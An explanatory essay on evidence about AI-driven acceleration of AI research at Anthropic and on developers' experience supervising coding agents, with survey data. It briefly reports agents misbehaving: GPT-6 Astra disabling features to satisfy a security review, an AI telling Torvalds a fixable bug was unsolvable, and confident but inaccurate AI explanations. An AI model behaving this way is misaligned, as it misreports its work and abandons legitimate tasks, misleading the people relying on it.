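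Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times the original speed. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

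The test shows superhuman skill at one real part of research, but the comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage. A person achieves a fourfold speedup in a working day, and would presumably do better with a month. Engineers at frontier labs have also spent years optimising their own training code, so a 52-fold speedup there is unlikely. And the task is ideal for an AI agent, which can use a timer and automatic checks to see immediately whether each change helped.

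A safety experiment from the same month gave Claude more freedom. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers first measured the weak supervisor's own performance and then the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between the two that a new method closed:

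gap closed = (score with the new method − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves and sharing their findings. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which matters because a lab only benefits from methods that still work at scale. A method can score well in a small experiment by exploiting quirks of that experiment.

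Neither test involved deciding what is worth studying. To test that kind of judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, winning half the time doesn't show that the model's judgment equals a researcher's. The improvement over five months is more informative, but choosing the next step in an investigation is a much narrower task than choosing a research programme.

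### From faster work to faster progress

Individual researchers can work much faster without their company's models improving much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. By the autumn, staff with access to the company's best internal model reported an average of about 12 times. These estimates are weak evidence. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and trials with developers had shown that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

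METR tried to measure the result directly during a visit to Anthropic from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

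METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but went further than the company in thinking they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

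So a 45-fold increase in code has come with a twelvefold gain in productivity, by staff estimates, and with models that improve about twice as fast. These figures differ partly because of exaggeration and partly because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and have to wait for the results.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz complains, its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. The case for imminence depends heavily on that finding, and readers have to take it on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admits that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defends them by saying that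 the details are commercially sensitive and would give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy if the acceleration is real, but secrecy would also be convenient for Anthropic because it is about to sell shares.

Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the data the company uses to track progress arrive late, so a further sharp acceleration could be under way before anyone there notices.

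### When a feedback loop runs away

Faster research today does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Each new model may do more of the research, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Economists who study this usually compare the two effects with a simple model.

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much ability a lab gets from a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. The model assumes that

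A = k × R^r

where k is a constant and r is the returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. With r at 1.25, each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, times as much research as the one before. A human workforce of constant size would therefore take 74% longer over each doubling, and progress would slow down.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and that its output rises in line with A. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the research that the lab gets done in a month. The next doubling needs 1.74 times the work from a workforce that is twice as productive, so it takes 1.74 / 2, or 0.87, times as long. The total time for all future doublings is

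T × (1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …) = T / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 × T

where T is the length of the first one. If that takes six months, the tenth takes about seven weeks, and the entire infinite series is over in less than four years. Efficiency can't really become infinite, of course. Physical limits would stop the process first, but it could make most of its gains before anyone had much time to react.

With r at 0.83, each doubling needs about 2.3 times as much research as the last. Productivity still only doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2.3 / 2, or 1.15, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling again takes six months, the tenth takes 21 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about ten years, compared with about three in the faster case.

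The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. Estimates from past software research fall on both sides of it, and a modest difference in r separates an explosion from a slowdown. METR's finding can't show which side of the threshold r is on, because progress speeds up at any value of r when AI goes from doing little of the research to doing much of it. The value of r determines whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows down.

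### The timeline models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds a more detailed version of this loop into its forecasts. Its model has three main inputs: coding labour, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a lab can run, and if one is scarce, adding more of the other helps less and less. Taste determines how much the lab learns from each experiment. The lab uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, though later gains are harder to find. Better software then produces better AI coders and researchers.

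In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the model to forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would meet most definitions of AGI, would exist before 2028.

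Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because staff are only one of the inputs. They then estimate the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
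| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together but far from independent. They rest largely on data from one company, and the authors say METR's report was their biggest single reason for changing their minds. The earliest date, February 2027, is also the least reliable. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up of 1.7 a probability below 4%. To get the February date, the authors discard the great majority of the model's simulated futures and rely on the few that match that speed-up. If the model failed to predict November 2026 because it is wrong about how AI research works, there is no particular reason to trust those few about 2027. When the authors added a further condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May,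 the forecast date moved later. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, leaves out research taste. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as chips and software improve, and that people concentrate on the rest. If AI does a share f of the work without taking up human time, the same staff can complete 1 / (1 − f) times as much. Automating half of the work doubles the amount they complete, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Computing power still limits what the extra work achieves. Kwa chose conservative assumptions, and the median forecast was that AI would do 99% of AI research by late 2032.

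The two forecasts differ by years partly because Kwa's model predates METR's visit to Anthropic. Forecasters also disagree so much because, under the formula, most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, and nobody has data on how hard that will be.

METR's report also changed minds outside the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The newsletter also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

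### From mathematics to AI research

Until the autumn of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

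Patel's argument starts from AI's recent mathematical proofs. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by late 2026 they had solved famous problems that had been open for decades. Toby Ord has pointed out that they did this by proving things, and have shown very little sign that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but thinks that if AI can do so much without those abilities, it may not need them to transform a field that depends on them less.

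Patel argues that AI research is such a field. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so they value a new idea like group theory more than a long list of solved conjectures. AI labs mainly want training methods that work, and will use one that nobody can explain. Patel also thinks that many advances in deep learning came from persistence and from combining existing ideas. His main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Researchers were already using its central mechanism, attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

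The distinction between the two fields is a good one, and it answers the objection that AI has produced proofs but no theories. The historical example is less convincing. In 2015 the transformer was one of countless possible combinations of known parts, and it looks obvious only in hindsight. Testing those combinations would also have taken computing time, a difficulty Pachocki partly concedes, and a design that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

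Some of Patel's critics use AI at work. One reader, Jim, asked whether Patel had "a real job" where he used AI every day, because what Patel described was "not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely accepts this observation. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn properly on the job, and he calls it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. His forecast can be right even if Jim is too, but it requires AI research to be unusually easy to automate, so that the AI it produces can fix what Jim complains about.

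### Erdil's objections

Ege Erdil is one of the better-known sceptics of a rapid intelligence explosion, though he has no obvious reason to play down automation. He helped to run Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI was still about three decades away.

Part of his case concerns computing power. Labs have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their history how much progress came from each. If research needs both, a sudden abundance of AI researchers would leave them waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

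In the feedback model, this could turn the explosion into a slowdown without any change to r. Suppose that research output depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, and that the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the productivity of the AI researchers then multiplies research output by √2, or 1.41. In the fast case above, where each doubling of efficiency needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, each doubling would take 1.74 / 1.41, or 1.23, times as long as the one before. The doublings would keep getting shorter only if AI labour had a weight above 0.8 instead of 0.5.

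This objection has good answers. Better software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips, and researchers who are better at choosing experiments waste fewer of them. Labs are also buying chips as fast as they can. METR, which had seen the internal data, found no serious bottleneck so far.

However, Anthropic has needed an enormous increase in AI labour to get its present speed-up. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250 times between January and September 2026. In April, it overtook the monthly cost of employees, excluding share-based pay. Much of that use is unrelated to research, and some of its benefits may not have appeared yet, so these figures can't be used to estimate r. But the pace of progress roughly doubled during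 a 250-fold rise in AI labour, and Anthropic could hardly afford a second increase of that size unless Claude became far cheaper to run.

Erdil also expects some tasks to remain hard to automate for a long time. AI has advanced fastest on work that people find difficult, such as mathematics, and more slowly on things they do without much thought, such as keeping track of a messy situation over several weeks. If such tasks make up a tenth of AI research and people can do them no faster than before, research can become at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest.

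Anthropic addresses a narrower version of this objection, that people still have to choose which problems to work on. It argues that breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good taste in problems, Anthropic argues, people who spend most of their time setting research direction can steer far more work than before, so the acceleration would still compound. It adds that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. This is a reasonable argument for much faster progress over the next few years, but superhuman research in 2027 would still require models to acquire that taste very soon, and the test with 129 wrong turns is thin evidence that they will.

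Erdil has also moved towards the other side. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, considerably earlier than the three decades he had forecast in 2025, though the two forecasts may not have been about exactly the same thing.

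## The developers' case that AI is a useful tool whose work must be checked

Many developers agree with Jim, the reader who asked Patel about having a real job. Developers who use coding agents every day, and often enjoy them, report that the hard part of their work remains. Simon Willison, who maintains an open-source data tool called Datasette, has used the tag "coding-agents" on 268 weblog posts. On 24 September 2026 he wrote that the more time he spends with agents, the more convinced he is that "they make software engineering even harder". He added that they can do amazing things, but that getting the most out of them takes extraordinary discipline and knowledge.

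The argument behind remarks like this has four steps. Writing code is a small part of building software. Code that looks right can contain expensive mistakes. Somebody therefore has to understand the system and answer for it. A tool that needs that much supervision can't replace people in general. Sceptics often also conclude that AGI is not near, but that doesn't follow without an extra assumption.

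### Writing code as a small part of the job

In August 2025 Willison (2025) estimated that language models made him two to five times as productive at typing code, which he called a small portion of his work. If typing code takes a quarter of a developer's week, doing it instantly would save only that quarter.

Willison was commenting on an essay by Colton Voege, a developer who doubted stories of tenfold gains. As quoted in beSpacific's *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, Voege found that agents struggled with larger codebases, misused less popular libraries and worked best for one-off scripts. Today's models are much better with large codebases and less popular libraries than those of mid-2025, which he was using. The point about the rest of the week has held up better. Tsonev argues in *The naked truth about AI-assisted coding* (2026) that the hardest part of the job is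 building systems that stay reliable, secure and maintainable. Laurie Voss, whom Willison quoted in September 2026, says the work that remains is finding out what people want, defining it precisely and making it pleasant to use.

The best-known case against the sceptics is Thomas Ptacek's June 2025 essay "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". Ptacek argued that most code on most projects is tedious and that models can write a large fraction of it. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Thomas Ptacek* (2025), he added that models don't get tired and that they do the bookkeeping and looking-up that lead people to put a project off for a year or a whole career. He accused extraordinarily talented people of doing work "that LLMs already do better, out of spite" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* opens with another critic's verdict of "half-baked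 ideas and shoddy reasoning".

Ptacek's argument weakens the first step. An agent that reads documentation, runs tests and looks for bugs is doing much more than typing, so the share of a developer's week that it can speed up has probably grown since Willison made his estimate. The argument affects the other steps much less, and Ptacek accepts one of them outright. He told his readers that they had always been responsible for whatever code they merged, with or without a language model.

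### Code that looks right

Spawn is an online game whose players change its world by typing requests. Its developers let a swarm of agents edit the live code and release new versions every hour. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, everything stopped working. Jacob Sansbury of Spawn wrote in October 2026 that Astra had "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". Willison, who passed the story on, thought the method was working surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining its use where mistakes are more serious.

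A failure like that does little harm because everybody notices it at once, and Spawn can undo a bad change in 30 seconds. Developers worry more about failures that people don't notice right away. In August 2026 Florian Herrengt described a team on its fourth attempt to have AI fix the same bug. A colleague asks the person who built the feature where the data comes from. That person doesn't know and asks Claude, which produces a long, confidently worded answer, and neither of them can tell whether any of it is true. Herrengt wrote this as a typical scene and didn't name a company, so it is a warning rather than evidence of how often such things happen.

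Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, has a similar complaint about the AI-written bug reports that strangers submit for the coding agent Pi. The reports include root causes and suggested fixes that are often inaccurate and "always full of confidence", he wrote in May 2026 in a passage Willison quoted. He would rather get just the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. Kenton Varda went further in July and banned his team from using AI-written descriptions of code changes. The descriptions listed details that reviewers could see in the code and left out what the change was for.

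Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, described the opposite problem in a note that Willison posted in August 2026. During what Torvalds called "a debug session from hell", the AI told him several times that the bug was unsolvable and that they should just write a report about it. He kept pushing, the AI kept adding debugging code and analysing the results, and they found the fault. He was grateful enough to let the AI write the description of the fix. A less stubborn or less expert user might have believed the AI and stopped.

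Mistakes are also more expensive when there is more code to maintain. In May 2026 James Shore, a software consultant, calculated a team's maintenance cost by multiplying the amount of code it has by the cost of maintaining each piece. If agents double the amount of code, the total doubles, and if the new code is also twice as hard to maintain, the total quadruples. To break even, a team that writes twice as much code has to halve the cost of maintaining each piece, and a team that writes eight times as much, as Anthropic's typical engineer does, has to cut it to an eighth. Shore's sum is right, but agents can do maintenance too. Voss expects the cost of reviewing, fixing and operating software to fall, as the cost of writing it has.

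### Someone who understands the system and answers for it

Ronacher (2026) gives the most original version of the third step, which is about teams. Developers on a large project need roughly the same understanding of how the system works, and in *The Tower Keeps Rising* he argues that friction used to maintain it. To change a colleague's storage code, a developer had to read it and ask questions, and both of them found out whether they still agreed about it. With agents, one person can add a login system, a second can add caching and a third can rebuild the database, all without talking to each other. Each change may be reasonable, and because nothing breaks straight away, "construction can continue after shared understanding has already collapsed".

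In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described how agents had turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of another language, Rust, in a little over three weeks. In that time curl merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that none of the copies have. Stenberg asked whether the copies would keep up. An agent could presumably copy those fixes across, but somebody first has to find the bugs and decide what curl should do about them.

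The person who prompts an AI agent doesn't always have to check its work. In an essay excerpted by Nielsen, Ronacher points out that a change takes a minute of prompting and a few minutes of waiting, while an honest review takes many times longer. In open-source projects, the maintainers do that review.

Accountability is another reason to check an agent's work. Willison doesn't read every line that another team writes. He uses its service and looks at the code only when something goes wrong. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admits that he has started to treat agents the same way. This makes him uncomfortable, because people are accountable for what they do and a team can build a reputation, while agents can't do either in the same sense.

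Human review is a weaker safeguard than some sceptics imply. The programmer Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, writes that reviewers miss bugs they aren't looking for and bugs that keep recurring, and that they miss more bugs of every kind when they have to stay alert all day. Agents make these problems worse by giving reviewers more to read. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026), in *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, therefore recommend explicit boundaries between parts of a system, mechanical checks, and human review only where speed creates risk.

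### How experienced developers supervise agents

In a study from the second half of 2025, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 developers with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. "Vibe" refers to vibe coding, which means accepting what a model writes without reading it.

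All 13 developers kept some control over the work. Nine were working in areas they knew and carefully reviewed every change. Three were working outside their specialism and let the agent lead. They didn't always read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results, and two of them refused to let it install extra software. The last developer used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase and made the changes himself. The developers also gave the agents work in small pieces. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time, and the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

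The survey respondents changed the agents' code about half the time. Huang and colleagues counted how many described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level plans and design | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
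| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Huang and colleagues recruited the developers through AI-related projects on GitHub, and about 6% of those invited replied. They rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 on a six-point scale, so prejudice against AI can't explain why they supervise agents so closely. But the study had no comparison group of developers who let agents work unsupervised, so it shows what careful developers do but can't show how much of that care was necessary.

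The study also took place while the tools were changing. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and one respondent said that they no longer had to break tasks into small pieces as they had a few months earlier. Huang and colleagues accept that developers may not need to read as much of newer tools' output line by line, but they expect human supervision to remain necessary.

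### The worry about losing skill

Of the 99 respondents, 65 said that their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. Sean Goedecke thinks this need for expertise is why vibe coding hasn't produced an explosion of useful apps. A user who can't tell when the model has made a bad design choice will keep building on it until the program is too tangled even for the agent to work on.

Most of today's experts learned by writing code themselves, and it isn't obvious how their successors will learn. Tsonev lists weaker fundamentals among the risks of AI-assisted coding. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, is relaxed about experienced programmers but has doubts about young ones who can't yet form a mental model of a program. He would have them learn by writing a small interpreter or database rather than by checking a model's output.

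Experienced developers can lose their understanding of their software too. In February 2026 Willison warned that if the core of an application becomes a black box, its developers can't reason about it confidently and new features get harder to plan. In a talk that Willison (2026) attended in July, Geoffrey Litt said that developers have to understand what an agent is building well enough to keep contributing ideas.

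None of these writers measured a loss of skill. Their worry also depends on how soon models can check code better than people can. If that happens soon, a generation that never learned to check code will have lost little of practical use. If it takes fifteen years, there could be a lot of AI-written software in the meantime and too few people able to judge it.

### Developers who changed their minds

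Many programmers date their change of mind to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, calls that month an inflection point and says the best model changed five times during it. In Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer with almost four decades of experience says they wrote their last line of code by hand late that year, without knowing it would be the last. Max Woolf, who had described himself as a sceptic of coding agents, tried them on increasingly ambitious projects and published the details in February 2026.

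Sanfilippo's writing shows how his view of AI changed. In an earlier post on antirez, he called AI "somewhat useless" so far, minutes after using it successfully. By January 2026 he was telling programmers not to fall for anti-AI hype. He accepted that the AI companies might never earn their money back and that their chief executives might talk nonsense, but wrote that "Programming changed forever, anyway" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mike McQuaid (2026) recommended the post to anyone who still thought the tools were useless.

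Most of these people first thought that agents were useless and later found them useful under supervision, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI is near. Graham Dumpleton, a veteran Python programmer, reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had written every line of his new testing library, wrapture. He said this was not vibe coding, because he had spent years on the problem and knew exactly what the result had to be. In November, he wrote about his next project that deciding what wasn't good enough yet was "still down to me".

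Some sceptics do expect agents to do more by themselves. Ronacher worries about teams losing their understanding, but the index of Ronacher's blog also lists a June 2026 post on why even people who doubt the value of running agents in long loops may end up with them.

### From "needs checking" to "AGI is not near"

The developers' argument works well against the claim that AGI has already arrived, at least under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy. Some of the best evidence that models still need checking comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in playing it down. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in September 2026 that production code written by Claude should have to meet a higher standard than human code. Without layers of tests and reviews, he warned, "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain". When Anthropic replaced its system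 for storing code, it found that skilled engineers had to steer Claude away from over-engineering parts of the design to guard against hypothetical dangers.

A sceptic who infers from the need for checking that AGI is not near has to assume that this need will shrink slowly. Some evidence supports that assumption. The need has persisted through several generations of models, and Willison made his remark about software engineering getting harder after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

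But the checking has changed a lot in a year. In the autumn of 2025, Huang and colleagues observed developers, most of whom read every change. By August 2026 Willison was describing line-by-line reading as one of several options, and never the most effective. It can hardly still be the rule at Anthropic, which merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Three of its engineers wrote in October that whether a person read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with it. Claude has reviewed and corrected most changes at least once before the engineers ask a colleague to look.

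The boldest example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate it from one programming language to another in 11 days. The result was more than a million lines long, too much to read. Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions, had models search each other's work for faults, and fixed the process that generated the code rather than the code itself. Claude Code switched to the new version in June 2026, and Willison quotes Sumner's report that "barely anyone noticed". Paul Dix, another developer, concluded that AI can produce highly complex software if people give it proper direction and a way to verify the result.

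Dix's condition is hard to meet. Bun had an old version to match and a thorough set of tests that didn't depend on the language. Most new software has neither, because nobody has worked out exactly what it should do. A few months after the Bun translation, Willison left Claude, on a whim, to build a database extension for more than 12 hours. He got what appeared to be a complete system, but said it was "not remotely feasible to review" and wasn't sure what to do with it.

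Developers reviewed each other's code for decades before language models, so the need for checking can show that an AI system falls short of a person only if the system needs more checking than a person does, or a different kind. Developers can make that case today, as Torvalds and Herrengt do. It will be harder to make if errors become rarer but checks remain because someone must be responsible for the work. A bank, for example, might want a named engineer to approve each change however good the model was. Checking would then continue after AGI arrived and would reveal little about what the model could do.

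The argument also doesn't refute Patel's forecast, because the forecast depends on automating AI research, not ordinary software work. None of the developers quoted here directly addresses this, and many aren't trying to forecast anything.

### Three kinds of scepticism

People often confuse doubts about what agents produce today with doubts about forecasts of AGI and distrust of the forecasters. In *RANT*, the Brazilian developer Fabio Akita (2026) doubts the forecasts but has little doubt about what agents can produce today. He uses AI heavily and wrote more than twenty posts in two months on how to use it properly, which for him means applying software engineering. He also says that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, will not replace all programmers in 2026, in 2027 "or anywhere near as soon as you think", though he expects them to replace the bad ones. Ptacek, although impatient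 with sceptics, wrote in November 2025 that he was not "awed by the magnitude of their powers", a remark that Willison reposted.

Sanfilippo tells programmers to focus on quality and testing and dismisses what chief executives say as irrelevant, but he also takes very powerful AI seriously. On antirez, he named the fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years as "avoiding extinction", which suggests that he sees AI as more than another programming tool.

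Anil Dash, a technologist and long-time blogger, expresses the strongest distrust of motives. In October 2025, Dash (2025) wrote in *The Majority AI View* that language models have real uses, but that absurd hype and forcing the models on everyone make those uses hard to focus on. He wants people to treat AI as a "normal technology", and accuses the companies behind the big platforms of being run by "authoritarian extremists". He objects much more to who controls AI than to AI itself. In June 2026, Dash (2026) urged people to choose good alternatives to the products of "Big AI" in *Maybe it's time for lots of little indie AIs to take over*. The writer and programmer Paul Ford expressed the same discomfort more personally in February 2026. According to Willison, Ford said that the people he loves hate AI and the people he hates love it, but that he is "annoyingly excited" anyway.

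Suspicion of motives is a good reason to give less weight to what Altman or Huang says about the singularity, but it has no bearing on a measurement that somebody else can repeat, and it can mislead. Dash points out that some of the people now promoting AI on LinkedIn previously promoted the blockchain. That is a fair reason to ignore them, but it is not evidence of whether an agent can fix a particular bug.

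Sceptics have biases too, and a few admit it. In *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, Glyph calls his factual analysis of AI "hopelessly negatively biased". His experiences with it have all been extremely bad, but he can't find compelling evidence to refute people who report better ones.

Dash also claims that most technical workers share his moderate view but keep quiet about it because they fear for their careers. His evidence for the majority is that virtually all the technical experts he talks to agree with him, but they are not a random sample of the industry. A year later, at least one large employer was telling its staff that they could report where AI didn't help. In guidance that Willison quoted in October 2026, Amazon told engineers that work that doesn't benefit from current AI tools is "a finding, not a failing". Amazon also asked them to document the reasons, tell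 their manager and look for solutions, so it still expects them to use AI where they can.

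## What surveys of developers show

Willison, Ronacher and Torvalds are not typical programmers, and Huang and colleagues surveyed only 99 people. Much larger surveys suggest that other programmers have similar habits and doubts. Most use AI at work, and few would trust it with an important decision. But these surveys rarely include questions about AGI, so they provide very little evidence of what programmers think about it.

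### How many developers use AI, and how much

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an annual survey. The 2026 edition was open from 23 June to 5 August and drew 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Of the 17,464 people who answered a question about which kinds of AI tools or agents they used in their jobs, 65.9% chose coding assistants or agents and 62.5% chose general chat tools. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% use no AI tools. Among daily users, 31% spend at least four hours a day with the tools, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026).

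JetBrains, which makes software for programmers and sells its own AI tools, surveyed developers between May and July 2026 and received 28,945 valid responses from 198 countries and regions, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work.

JetBrains also asked over 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was written entirely by agents, what percentage they wrote with some AI help and what percentage they wrote alone. The averages in JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) are about 47%, 38% and 27%. They add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. Only about 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code,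 so Anthropic's engineers, with Claude making over 90% of contributions, rely on agents much more than most developers do.

### What happened to trust between 2025 and 2026

More than 49,000 people took part in the previous year's survey, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The survey asked how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. Of the 33,244 who answered, 33% trusted it at least somewhat, including 3% who trusted it highly, while 46% distrusted it and the rest took neither side (Stack Overflow, 2025).

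Those results were much worse than the previous year's. In 2024, 43% of respondents trusted AI's accuracy (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 2025) and 31% distrusted it (Shein, *Stack Overflow*, 2025). Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, told Shein that she had expected confidence to grow as the tools matured, and that only 29% of developers thought the tools could handle complex problems, down from 35%. (Stack Overflow's results page describes these as the shares who thought the tools struggled, but its own breakdown of the answers supports Yepis.) These surveys predate November 2025, when better models changed many programmers' minds.

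The 2026 survey asked developers under what conditions they trust AI. Almost half said they trusted it when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they trusted it for important decisions. Neither figure shows whether trust has risen or fallen since 2025, when 33% said they trusted AI's accuracy, because the two surveys asked different questions. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong could have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy and in 2026 that they trusted it when they could check its work, without having changed their mind.

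The questions about use changed as well, so Stack Overflow's headline figures of 84% for 2025 and 65.9% for 2026 are not comparable. The 2025 figure counts respondents who used AI tools or planned to, while the 2026 figure leaves out people who only plan to use AI and those who use only other kinds of AI tool. The share who used no AI fell from 21.5% to 17.2%, which is a better comparison but still a rough one. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the older question was about people's "development process", while the new one is about their role at work. The survey has also stopped asking people whether they are developers by profession.

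### Why developers use tools they don't trust

Developers can use AI agents heavily while having little trust in them if checking an answer is much quicker than producing it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a developer needs 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt. If the attempt is wrong, the developer does the task by hand. With an agent that is right half the time, the average is 15 minutes plus half of 60, or 45 minutes. The agent saves time on average as long as it is right more than a quarter of the time.

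The calculation changes if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or if nobody can check. Important decisions are often this hard to check. A team may not find out for years whether it chose the right database design, and by then changing it is expensive. This probably explains much of the gap between "almost half" and 6.6%.

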